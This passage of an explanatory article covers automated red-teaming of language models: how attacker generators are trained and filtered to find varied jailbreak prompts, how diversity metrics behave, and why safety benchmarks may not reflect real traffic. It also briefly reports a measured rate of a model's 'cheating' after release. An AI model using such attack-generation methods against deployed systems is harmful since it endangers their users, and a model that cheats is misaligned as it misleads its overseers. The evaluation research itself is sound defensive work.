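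The better evidence comes from training the target on one method's prompts and attacking it with another's. A small open model trained to refuse prompts from an earlier GFlowNet still gave harmful answers to 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks. After training on prompts from Active Attacks, it gave harmful answers to only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's. This comparison doesn't need an embedding or a list of categories to measure variety. If learning to refuse one set of prompts protects against another set, but not the other way round, the first set probably contains more kinds of attack.

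The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but that ratio is imprecise because it depends on a handful of prompts. With 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is less than one prompt per run. The 31.28% also had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points over three runs. Over four targets, the average rates were 28% and 0.24%, which is still a large difference in coverage but lowers the ratio to about 117.

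### Likeness as a weight or a threshold

Red-team training already contains a kind of similarity filter. According to Kwon and colleagues, classifiers sometimes give gibberish a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3, so an attacker with no other guidance can earn a steady reward by generating nonsense. To keep prompts readable, developers also measure how likely a reference model is to generate them. This model, usually the attacker before training, serves as the reference sample.

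Kwon and colleagues tried several ways of using this likelihood. They counted the distinct attacks for the earlier GFlowNet objective and for a new one that compares prompts in pairs:

| Use of the likelihood | Earlier objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the reward by it | 14 | 20 |
| Require a minimum for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Require a minimum for the least likely words | 67 | 108 |

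Without a constraint, neither objective found any successful attacks. Multiplying by the likelihood helped only a little, because it heavily favours typical wording. If each word in a prompt has a probability of about 0.1, a 20-word prompt has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ and a 30-word prompt 10⁻³⁰. If both succeed equally often, multiplication makes the shorter one ten billion times as common. With a minimum likelihood of 10⁻³⁵ instead, both pass and count the same.

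A minimum likelihood for the whole prompt still penalises long prompts and rare words such as names. The last row avoids some of this by averaging only the least likely words, which is enough to detect gibberish. But the minimum has to be strict enough, because a very lenient one led to no successful attacks, as if there were no constraint.

How the researchers enforced likeness affected the variety of attacks more than how they trained the attacker. Replacing multiplication with the minimum for the least likely words increased the number of distinct attacks about fivefold under either training objective. The paper's main proposal, a new objective, increased it by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6. Two simpler alternatives to that objective found 106 and 110 distinct attacks, about the same as its 108. However, a further step that ignores small differences in reward, and works only with the new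 objective, raised the count to 121.

A tester who filters finished prompts faces the same choice. A percentile threshold keeps unusual prompts if they score above it. Keeping the 200 candidates most similar to the reference sample favours the most ordinary prompts, and if the generator repeats itself, all 200 may be versions of one prompt.

### Separating fidelity from diversity

A set-level distance can detect the repetition, but a Wasserstein distance alone doesn't distinguish it from other faults. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split the distance into two parts:

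fidelity cost = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

diversity cost = W(X, Y) − fidelity cost

The fidelity cost matches each generated item to its nearest reference item, even if many generated items share the same match. If the generated items are heaps of earth and the reference items are holes, this is the lowest-cost plan for moving the earth when every hole has unlimited room. The Wasserstein distance also requires the earth to fill every hole, and the diversity cost is the extra cost of meeting that requirement.

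For the reference {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the split gives:

| | Shifted {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | Collapsed {3, 3, 3, 3, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity cost | 0.2 | 0 |
| Diversity cost | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the shifted set, only the 6 has no exact match, and it is 1 away from the nearest reference number, so the average distance is 0.2. In the collapsed set, every item has an exact match, so its entire penalty comes from the reference numbers it fails to cover, as with a generator that repeats one typical attack.

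Wang and colleagues convert each cost into a score with exp(−cost/κ), where κ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference sample, here 1.6. The shifted set scores 0.88 for fidelity and 0.61 for diversity, and the collapsed set scores 1.00 and 0.47. Multiplying a set's two scores gives the score for its whole Wasserstein distance.

Most of the shifted set's cost counts as a lack of diversity, even though its numbers are as spread out as the reference numbers, because diversity here means coverage of the reference sample and nothing in the shifted set covers the 1. The effect is stronger for a set that lies far from the reference sample. The set {11, 12, 13, 14, 15} has a fidelity cost of 8 and a diversity cost of 2. Five copies of the number 5 have the same diversity cost, because 5 is the nearest reference number for every item in both sets.

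A varied batch of attacks would get a poor diversity score if the attacks were unlike any on record. The tester should check the fidelity cost first and, if it is high, measure the variety within the batch separately.

### Controlled tests of the split

Wang and colleagues checked the two scores on text whose topics they knew. They made ten collections, five from academic papers and five from Wikipedia, each with ten topics. Half of the text on every topic went into the reference sample. They used the other half to build sets covering from one to ten topics. As the number of topics grows, the sets should become more diverse but stay equally faithful.

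The diversity score rose in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per added topic. The fidelity score had no clear trend in eight of them but rose in the other two, in one case by 0.0054 per topic, about 40% as fast as diversity. The two scores therefore separate diversity from fidelity well, but not perfectly.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the ten topics one at a time with unrelated ones, for example moving from computer science towards physics, philosophy and art. The fidelity score fell by slightly less than 0.01 per topic. At that rate, even replacing all ten would lower it by only about 0.1, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 would mean little. They also scored the unused half of all ten original topics against the reference half, which gives a baseline for comparing real data with real data.

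Their experiment with school mathematics problems is closer to what happens in red-teaming. To make each set, they took between 0.1% and 10% of the roughly 7,400 training problems in GSM8K, a standard collection, and had a language model write variations on them. The least diverse set contained 999 variations on each of about seven problems. The most diverse contained nine on each of about 740, so all the sets were about the same size. For the reference sample, they used one variation on every original problem, because differences in writing style between the originals and the variations could have hidden the differences in the mathematics.

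They then trained a small model on each set and tested it on unseen GSM8K problems. Across the seven sets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the diversity score and −0.67 with fidelity. Seven sets are too few to conclude that higher fidelity was harmful, but the result suggests that a tester who chose the set with the highest fidelity would not have chosen the best one.

Common clustering programs found no clear groups in the embeddings of the mathematics problems, so sorting the problems into categories would not have helped much. Wang and colleagues instead computed transport directly between individual problems, and the split still detected the difference in variety.

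They also reversed the comparison, measuring one fixed set against increasingly broad references, and the set's fidelity score rose. If the bank's 40 recorded attacks are a narrow selection, a varied batch of generated attacks will score low on fidelity for that reason alone.

### Novelty rewards

Another approach is to reward the attacker for writing prompts unlike earlier ones. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in an attacker that accepts a written description of what to look for. The training goals and the goals in one of the two tests came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. A second language model judged each answer during training.

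Without a novelty reward, training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it had trained on and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Its successful attacks became only slightly less varied, probably because the researchers supplied much of the variety by giving the attacker thousands of different instructions, each with a specific goal.

For the novelty reward, they collected the prompts the attacker had written before training. During training, a new prompt earned an extra reward for having a low average similarity to this collection. This reverses the usual similarity filter, because prompts score higher the less they resemble the reference sample.

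The novelty reward worked well in one set-up. The success rate dropped slightly on practised goals but rose on new ones, and the successful attacks were more varied than before training. In another set-up, which had given the best results without the reward, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded on the practised goals. Each result comes from a single run, so it isn't clear whether the set-up or chance caused the difference.

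Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse, but the sizes of the rewards may have contributed. They weighted the two rewards equally and, in describing these runs, put the reward for a successful attack at 0.2. Suppose the novelty reward is 1 minus the average similarity. A successful prompt with a similarity of 0.5 then earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a failed one with a similarity of 0.1 earns 0.9, so the attacker would do better by writing something irrelevant. If success earned 1.0, as in the paper's main results, the successful prompt would earn 1.5 and the failed one still 0.9. The reward sizes can't be the whole explanation, since the run that went well also used 0.2.

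Rewarding prompts for being unlike a fixed collection has another weakness. The reward depends on each prompt separately, so the argument about prompts A and B applies again. One prompt has the best combination of success and novelty, and the attacker gets the highest reward by repeating it. Rewarding distance from the attacker's own recent prompts avoids this, because a repeated prompt gradually becomes less novel.

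In Kwon and colleagues' tests, however, adding such a reward to PPO raised the number of distinct attacks only from three to four, and the success rate fell from 91.7% to 36.8%. They were comparing it with their own method, so another team might have tuned it better.

### Novelty rewards against similarity filters

A tester who combines a novelty reward with a similarity filter may find that they work against each other. The filter keeps a prompt y only if its similarity s(y) is at least τ, while the reward is

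reward(y) = success(y) + λ(1 − s(y))

The reward increases as s(y) falls, until the prompt drops below τ and the filter discards it.

Suppose the bank sets τ at 0.65, the 5th percentile of its recorded attacks' scores. A generator without a novelty reward writes prompts that score around 0.8, and nearly all of them pass. With the reward, the average score drops to 0.5 and the filter discards most of the prompts. If the bank instead builds the filter into the training, the generator will tend to write prompts that score just above 0.65. These are about as unusual as the filter permits, but they may still all be alike.

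Changing λ or τ shifts the balance between the two rules but leaves them in conflict. Having them measure different things is more effective. Kwon and colleagues' minimum for the least likely words checks only whether a prompt is readable, so the attacker is free to vary its subject. Similarly, the bank could compare a prompt's style with that of recorded attacks and its subject with those of prompts already accepted, which would allow a prompt to be both realistic and new.

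### Quotas and set-level checks

Quotas are the simplest way to prevent one kind of attack from dominating. With 1,024 prompts, 11 categories and a limit of 93 per category, a generator that produces only one category would have only 93 prompts accepted, and the tester would see that the other ten categories are empty. Padmakumar and colleagues report success separately for each goal. They argue that a classifier may recognise many kinds of harm while the attacker learns to provoke only one, such as profanity.

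A quota depends on accurate labels. In Kwon and colleagues' study, no attacker produced anything in the category for sexual crimes, and the researchers believe the classifier labelled such prompts as violent crime. Padmakumar and colleagues recorded no successes for several goals because their generated instructions no longer matched what the automatic detector checked for. A tester who sees an empty category should therefore check the classifier before concluding that the target is safe.

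Someone also has to think of the categories in advance. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method, fills a grid of predefined topics and styles. After Kwon and colleagues trained a target to refuse Rainbow Teaming's prompts, 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still succeeded against it. The grid may have left large gaps, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper gives Rainbow Teaming's own success rate as 66% in one table and lists only 38 successes in 1,024 attempts (under 4%) in another.

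Set-level checks need no categories, and they can detect that a batch lacks a kind of attack nobody has named, as long as the reference sample includes that kind. The bank could compute the fidelity and diversity costs for many random splits of its recorded attacks and set a separate percentile threshold for each cost. A generator that repeats one typical attack would pass on fidelity and fail on diversity. If both thresholds were set at the 95th percentile, the bank would reject up to 10% of genuine batches.

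The check can't repair a batch that fails it, because deleting copies doesn't add the missing kinds of attack. The check is most useful during generation, when the bank can still change the instructions or retrain the generator.

The bank also has to choose which reference sample the batch should match. Real attackers repeat themselves too, and if 30 of the 40 recorded attempts had used the same trick, a batch that used it in 75% of its prompts would have a low diversity cost. That mix is right for estimating how often attacks succeed in actual use. To find weaknesses, the bank would do better to compare the batch with a reference sample that contains each known kind of attack equally often.

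## Repeated filtering against a partial reference sample

Red-team generators lose variety because training rewards the attacks that succeed. A similarity filter can also narrow the output of a generator that started out varied, if the accepted items influence what it writes next. The bank would create this feedback loop if it showed its generator the messages that passed the filter and asked for 200 more like them.

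Qiao and colleagues, whose per-item Wasserstein scores appeared earlier, studied this loop in training data. They trained each new version of their image models on pictures that the previous version had generated and a filter had accepted. Models that train on their own output tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Filtering is a common remedy, but Qiao and colleagues argue that it can speed up the collapse when the reference sample covers only part of the real data.

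### A mild filter applied ten times

Suppose a generator produces numbers that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the filter keeps the central 95%. It rejects everything more than c = 1.96 standard deviations from the average. The variance of the survivors is

1 − 2cφ(c) / 0.95 ≈ 0.76

where φ(c), about 0.058, is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. Rejecting 5% of the items removes 24% of the variance because those items were the furthest from the average.

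If the generator is trained on the items that pass the filter, its next batch follows a narrower bell curve with a variance of 0.76. A tester who resets the cut-off to keep the central 95% of that batch removes another 24% of the variance, and after ten rounds about 6% of the original variance (0.76¹⁰) is left. If the tester keeps the original limits of ±1.96, fewer items fall outside them each time and the variance shrinks far more slowly.

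| Variance left after | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator never learns from accepted items | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Generator learns, cut-off stays fixed | 76% | 51% | 42% |
| Generator learns, cut-off reset each round | 76% | 25% | 6% |
| As above, but learning from the original data and all accepted items so far | 88% | 69% | 60% |

A tester can easily reset a cut-off by accident, either by adding accepted messages to the reference sample or by always keeping the best 200 of 210 candidates instead of everything above a fixed score.

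The acceptance rate does not reveal a loss of diversity. With a fixed cut-off, the filter rejects 5% of the first batch and 0.3% of the tenth, so the generator seems to have become more realistic when it has only stopped writing unusual messages. With a cut-off that is reset for each batch, the rejection rate stays at 5%. It is safer to compute the cut-off once, from the original reference sample, and to measure each batch's diversity against that same sample.

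An example with single numbers exaggerates how fast the variance shrinks, because embeddings vary in many directions at once. In ten dimensions, a filter that rejects the 5% of items furthest from the average leaves 94% of the variance in each direction after one round, and about 54% after ten rounds if the cut-off is reset each time.

### The two theorems

Qiao and colleagues prove that the loss continues until nothing is left, even in the gentlest version of the loop, where the generator learns from everything accepted so far. In their model, a program repeats four steps:

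1. It fits a bell curve in several dimensions to a pool of data.
2. It draws new candidates from that curve.
3. It keeps the fraction α of the candidates that lie closest to a target u*, which stands for the centre of the filter's reference sample.
4. It adds them to the pool.

Because α is a fraction of the current batch, the cut-off resets itself every round.

Without step 3, the loop is nearly harmless. The paper restates an earlier result that, when each round adds n items, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of its original value, or 98% for n = 100.

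Theorem 1 says that with step 3 the pool's average moves to u* and its variance goes to zero. The squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between the fitted curve and the original one approaches

‖u* − μ₀‖² + Tr(Σ₀)

where μ₀ is the original average and Tr(Σ₀) is the original variance added up over all dimensions. The first term is the cost of a target in the wrong place. The second remains even if the target is exactly right, so a well-centred reference doesn't prevent the collapse as long as the filter keeps favouring items near the centre.

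By Theorem 2, the total variance after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), a power law. The exponent ψ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the filter narrows the batch in the direction where the narrowing is weakest. In the example with single numbers, ψ is 0.24, so each tenfold increase in the number of rounds leaves about 57% of the variance. The 60% in the last row of the table falls to 36% after 100 rounds and 21% after 1,000. Most of the variance is therefore lost early, which matters because testers are more likely to run ten rounds than a thousand.

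Both theorems assume that the filter's score has a single peak and falls in every direction from it, and that the generator starts close to the peak. Theorem 2 also assumes that the generator stays close in every round. A partial reference sample may well break these assumptions, because its centre can lie far from what the generator writes. The pool can then spread out for a while, since it holds both the old items and new ones nearer the target.

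Simulations suggest that the bell curve matters less. Qiao and colleagues tried four other shapes, including mixtures of separate groups and a distribution with more extreme values. After 200 rounds, the filtered pools had 1.5% to 14% of their original spread, while unfiltered pools had 95% to 104%. Adding 500 items per round instead of 100 made no consistent difference. In a mixture with groups of unequal size, the smallest group ended with 16% to 17% of the weight, compared with 21% to 28% without the filter.

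None of these experiments involved a test generator. A language model given 20 accepted messages as examples can also draw on its training and may write about something that none of the 20 mention, so the rates above don't predict the bank's results. The effect would probably be in the same direction, because messages the filter accepts less often become rarer among the examples, and the generator imitates the examples. The bank can easily keep the losses from compounding by starting every batch from the same original examples, although the filter would still remove the same share of unusual messages each time.

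### References from one site, language or period

Suppose 10% of the bank's customers write in Spanish, but the reference sample comes from a branch where everyone writes in English. The filter accepts 95% of the generated English messages and 80% of the Spanish ones. After one round, the Spanish share falls from 10% to 8.6%, which few testers would notice. If each new batch has the same mix as the last accepted one, each round multiplies the ratio of Spanish to English messages by 80/95, and after ten rounds the Spanish share is 2%. If the filter accepted only 20% of the Spanish messages, their share would drop to 2.3% after one round and 0.1% after three.

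A fixed cut-off doesn't help here, because it treats the two languages differently in every round. The discarded messages are valid tests, and the bank would lose them where its staff are least likely to notice, since nobody at that branch reads Spanish messages. The same happens to questions from another country or season if the reference sample has none.

Qiao and colleagues tested partial references on three image collections. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains celebrities' faces. They began with a good generator, trained on 50,000 images. They divided real images among ten parties so that each had a very uneven mix, and used these images only as references. In each round, the generator produced 200,000 candidates, the filter added 50,000 of them to a pool, and a new generator trained on 50,000 images drawn from the pool. When the only reference was a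 set of airplane images and the filter chose the candidates closest to the average of that set, the mix of classes narrowed quickly.

The table shows the results after ten rounds with uneven references. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the averages and spreads of real and generated embeddings, so lower is better. Recall is the share of real images that lie within the region the generated ones cover, so higher recall means more diversity.

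| How the filter chose | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | STL-10 FID | STL-10 recall | CelebA FID | CelebA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 0.53 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the reference average | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 0.58 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Closest match to the reference spread | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 0.55 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Shared reference: one averaged sample | 85 | 0.57 | 69 | 0.63 | 75 | 0.62 |
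| Shared reference: a score from each party | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 0.71 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, both filters with a partial reference did worse than random choice, and the one that favoured the average lost the most diversity. The results on the other datasets fit the theory less well. On STL-10, the same two filters had a worse FID than random choice but slightly better recall, so lost diversity can't fully explain the worse FID. On faces, they beat random choice on both measures. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because faces are so alike that even a biased reference shows what a face should look like.

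Another method used no reference. It grouped the candidates into clusters and selected the image nearest each cluster's centre. Its FID was 102 on CIFAR-10, 89 on STL-10 and 87 on CelebA, at least as good as both partial-reference filters on all three datasets. A tester with data from only one site might get better results by spreading the selection across the candidates than by comparing them with that data.

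In a small experiment with text, the researchers also repeatedly trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on news summaries, and kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with a reference drawn only from technology news. On all other topics, the resulting model did worse than one trained on randomly chosen summaries. The gap appeared in the early rounds and persisted.

### A reference built from several parties' data

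Hospitals and banks often can't pool their data, so Qiao and colleagues looked for ways to combine references without exchanging the original data. In the "one averaged sample" method, the parties build a Wasserstein barycentre, the sample with the smallest average squared distance from theirs. A server sends out a draft, each party moves it part of the way towards its own data, and the server averages the results and repeats. The parties send only the points they have moved. This does not guarantee privacy, so the researchers suggest adding random noise for parties that need a guarantee.

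For single numbers, the barycentre of two equally large samples is found by sorting both and averaging the values at each position. The barycentre of {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8, 9} is {4, 5, 6}, which resembles neither sample. A filter with this reference would rank a 5, which appears in neither party's data, above a 1 or a 9. An averaged reference is therefore a poor choice when the parties' data are very different.

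The other method keeps the parties separate. Each one scores every candidate against a stand-in for its own data, and the program picks the set of candidates that maximises

Σₖ log(1 + total score from party k)

Because of the logarithm, each further item for the same party adds less. If the selected items have a total score of 9 from party A and 0 from party B, an item worth 1 to A adds log(11/10), about 0.10, while an item worth 1 to B adds log 2, about 0.69. The program therefore favors items that are valuable to parties with low totals.

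This method had the best FID on all three collections. Another test varied how unevenly the data were divided. For very uneven divisions, this method's FID stayed around 56, while the barycentre's was about 72 and improved to about 65 as the parties' data became more alike. However, the parties can compute the barycentre once and reuse it, whereas the separate scores need new stand-ins for every batch.

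These results come from conditions that favour shared references, because the ten parts came from a single collection and together covered all of its classes, so the combined reference had no large gaps. If ten branches of the bank all serve English speakers, combining their messages adds no Spanish ones. Qiao and colleagues also warn that if most of the parties are biased, or someone has tampered with their data, the shared reference will enforce that bias on everyone.

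### Broad references and a steady supply of real data

The paper partly supports the objection that the collapse comes from an artificial set-up, and that a broad reference or some real data in each round would prevent it. When Qiao and colleagues divided the images evenly, so that every party had a representative mix, the same filters slowed the decline instead of worsening it. Their image experiments also left the original training images out of the pool, which removed one safeguard.

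Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, give the best evidence for a broad reference. They trained a VAE on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, they kept the 10% of images of each digit that a second model rated most realistic. When they had trained the second model on 60,000 real images, the VAE's FID improved to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a VAE trained on all 60,000.

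The cut-off was reset in every round, yet nothing collapsed, probably for two reasons. The score measured how real an image looked, so many different images could score well, whereas the theorems assume a score with a single peak. The quota for each digit also kept the easy digits from dominating. Even so, Yi and colleagues think the filter rejected too many of the images that were hard to generate, and that this explains part of the remaining gap. When the second model had seen fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed.

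The paper also proves a result for a simpler problem, estimating the slope of a line from data filtered by a fixed acceptance rule. The estimate converges to the value the filter scores as most likely, whether or not that value is true. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value reached.

In their experiment with news summaries, as in the technology-only one, they kept the outputs that shared the most words with a reference, but they compared each summary with the human-written one for the same article. Over 15 rounds, the model improved and then levelled off. The models and datasets differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice of reference mattered more than the scoring method.

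*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which people pick their favourite among several generated items. If the generator learns from these picks alone, it eventually produces only the items people like most. If a fixed share s of each round's material is real, the generator's output stays within a limited distance of the real data, because every kind of item keeps at least s times its share of that data. With 20% real messages in each round, the bank's Spanish messages could never fall below 2% of the material.

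The same real data can be reused each round, but their share of the pool has to stay constant to keep the variance from going to zero. In Qiao and colleagues' theorems, the original data remain in the pool but their share shrinks every round, and the variance still goes to zero.

A constant share limits the loss without preventing it. In the example with a reset cut-off, the variance settles at

s / (1 − 0.76(1 − s))

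which is about 32% of the original when a tenth of the material is real and 81% when half of it is. A small share may also fail if someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect of deliberately misleading choices.

The safeguard also depends on where the real data come from. If they come from the same English-speaking branch as the reference sample, they contain no Spanish messages, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. If the bank has real Spanish messages, it should also add them to the reference sample so that the filter stops rejecting similar ones.

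## Safety benchmarks compared with real user traffic

The bank's reference sample was partial because it came from the English-speaking branch, but the messages were at least from people the chatbot serves. For safety tests, it is less clear whose messages should form the reference sample. Nearly every prompt in a safety benchmark tries to make a chatbot cause harm, which most users never do. A tester could compare generated safety tests with either ordinary traffic or attacks, and the filter would keep very different prompts depending on that choice.

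### AdvBench, HarmBench and 9,089 user queries

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two widely used safety benchmarks with ordinary use. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400, and most of their prompts are requests that a safe model should refuse. The reference sample was 9,089 distinct opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

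Kaur represented each prompt in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to words that appear in few prompts. The second, a neural embedding, represents the prompt as a list of 384 numbers.

| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Neural embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to user queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover only a narrow range of possible prompts.

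They probably do, but a set of real messages on a single topic would give the same kind of ratio. Suppose two of the bank's messages have a similarity of 0.3 if they are about the same topic and 0.02 if they aren't. Its 200 real messages about passwords, a fifth of the total, then have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other and 0.076 to the whole sample, almost a fourfold difference.

The paper doesn't report how similar user queries are to one another. If that similarity is also about 0.05, user queries resemble benchmark prompts as much as they resemble each other, and the low figures in the second row mostly reflect the variety of things people ask about.

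Kaur also computed set-level distances using maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance with 500 random lines. The distances between the two benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, and the distances between the benchmarks and user queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020. Kaur doesn't specify which measure or representation each number belongs to.

These ranges overlap almost completely, so AdvBench seems to be about as far from HarmBench as either is from ordinary traffic. This supports Kaur's point that the two benchmarks together don't show where real use lies. It fits less well with the claim that they are partly redundant, because benchmarks that largely duplicated each other should be closer together than either is to everyday questions. Batch size explains a little of the distance between the benchmarks. By the formula given earlier, the chance distance between sets of 520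 and 400 prompts is 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the chance distance between either benchmark and the 9,089 queries.

The section on distributions has no baseline for how far apart two samples of real traffic are, such as the distance between 520 random user queries and the rest. A rough calculation can partly replace it. If the figures are sliced Wasserstein distances between neural embeddings of length 1, chance alone would produce distances of about 0.003 to 0.004. The measured distances are several times that, so the benchmarks very likely differ from ordinary traffic, as expected for lists of harmful requests. But this doesn't show that the difference is large, because two samples of ordinary traffic from different countries might be just as far apart.

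### From a clean test to a claim about deployment

Kaur's main argument doesn't depend on these measurements. Let Q be the distribution that the tests come from and P the deployment distribution. If a model causes no harm in n independent tests, its harm rate on Q is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 tests this is 0.57%, or one in 174. The result does not bound the harm rate on P unless the tester adds a linking assumption, a claim about how P and Q are related. Without one, all the model's failures could lie among inputs that are very rare in Q but very common in P.

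Suppose the bank's chatbot mishandles every message in Spanish but no others. Spanish messages make up one in 1,000 of the inputs from which the bank draws its tests, but 10% of what customers send. A set of 520 tests has a 59% chance of containing no Spanish. If it contains none, the chatbot passes every test, and the bank reports a harm rate of at most 0.57%. The actual rate in use is 10%, more than 17 times as high.

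The simplest linking assumption is that P and Q are the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this assumption openly and study a different problem, which is that a deployed model receives far more queries than any test contains. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

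log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst query in a much larger set. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But a language model had written all the queries, and both sets came from the same source. The experiment therefore supports forecasting from a small set of queries to a large one, but applying the results to real queries remains an assumption. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial with real users would partly help, though not with changes over time.

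A weaker assumption is that no kind of input is more than M times as common in use as in the tests. The harm rate in use is then at most M times the rate in the tests. The same M determined how many candidates rejection sampling could keep. If M is 3, the limit of 0.57% becomes 1.7%. In the Spanish example, M is 100 and the limit is 57%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

A small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee a small M, but it limits the difference in harm between P and Q if the probability of harm changes only gradually between similar inputs. Language models often violate that condition, since a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

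Testers who use adversarial benchmarks often also assume that the tests are harder than real use, so a model that rarely fails them will fail even less often in deployment. This is reasonable if the model has learned to avoid harm, but not if it has only learned to refuse certain wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench contain far more openly alarming language than real attackers are likely to use.

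Similar prompts also weaken the result on Q itself, because the limit assumes independent tests. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones under Kaur's correction.

Benchmarks still have value, as Kaur argues. A model that causes harm on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests without a failure. For a harm rate of 0.01%, the same assurance takes 29,956 tests. Applying the results to real traffic also requires the linking assumption, which more tests from the same source don't satisfy.

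### Ordinary users or attackers as the reference

A study from OpenAI offers evidence for making tests resemble ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a uniform sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved and later compared this with its behavior after release.

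They also made predictions from an existing benchmark of real prompts, selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The comparison covered kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The uniform sample predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is little better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so realistic prompts were not enough for accurate predictions, and the mix of prompts also had to match real traffic.

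The evidence is limited to at most 27 changes, from nine kinds of content and three releases. For GPT-5.4, the uniform sample gave better estimates of frequency than the selected prompts for six of the nine kinds. However, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. For one form of cheating, the rate predicted from the sample was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which can involve the software that generates replies as well as the tools.

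The opposing view is that attackers choose inputs because they are unusual. If one in 10,000 of the bank's messages is an attack, a uniform sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A percentile threshold based on such a sample may discard every generated attack, since nothing in the sample resembles one. The current share of attacks is also a poor predictor of the future share, because someone who finds a prompt that works can send it thousands of times or publish it. Williams and colleagues agree that traditional evaluations remain crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks.

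Both sides are right about different claims. A bank needs the mix of real messages to estimate how often its chatbot will fail, and strong attacks, however rare, to find out whether a determined person can make it fail. A single average is a poor measure of how well the chatbot resists attacks. If it fails on 1% of ordinary messages and 40% of attacks, and one message in 1,000 is an attack, the overall failure rate is 1.04%. Halving the failures on attacks would lower it only to 1.02%.

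Using two references and reporting the results separately is therefore better. Kaur similarly recommends reporting the distance to each part of the deployment mix, which includes ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks in various languages and disguises.

Kaur measured the benchmarks' distance from ordinary use but not from real attacks, and acknowledges that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large public sample of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

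The available substitutes have problems. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises public attack collections for relying on old, repetitive templates that many defences already recognise. Other collections come from hacking competitions, where players try to solve puzzles such as making a model print a set phrase. A filter that used either kind of collection as its reference would favour prompts that resemble old templates or puzzles, and might reject a plausible new fraud.

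A tester without recorded attacks can write a specification instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, recommends listing the categories of attack and setting a minimum number of prompts and a range of difficulty for each. The list has the same weakness as the quotas for red-team generators, because someone has to think of every category. The chapter also recommends including harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score very well. A filter that compares candidates only with attacks would discard these harmless prompts.

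### How much user prompts change

Ordinary traffic isn't a single fixed reference either. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. It compares prompts from different periods between April 2023 and May 2024, from nine places, and from groups of users defined by when they started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.

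They measured similarity with MAUVE, which equals 1 for identical sets. They also measured 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection, a baseline that Kaur's comparison lacks. These pairs averaged 0.96.

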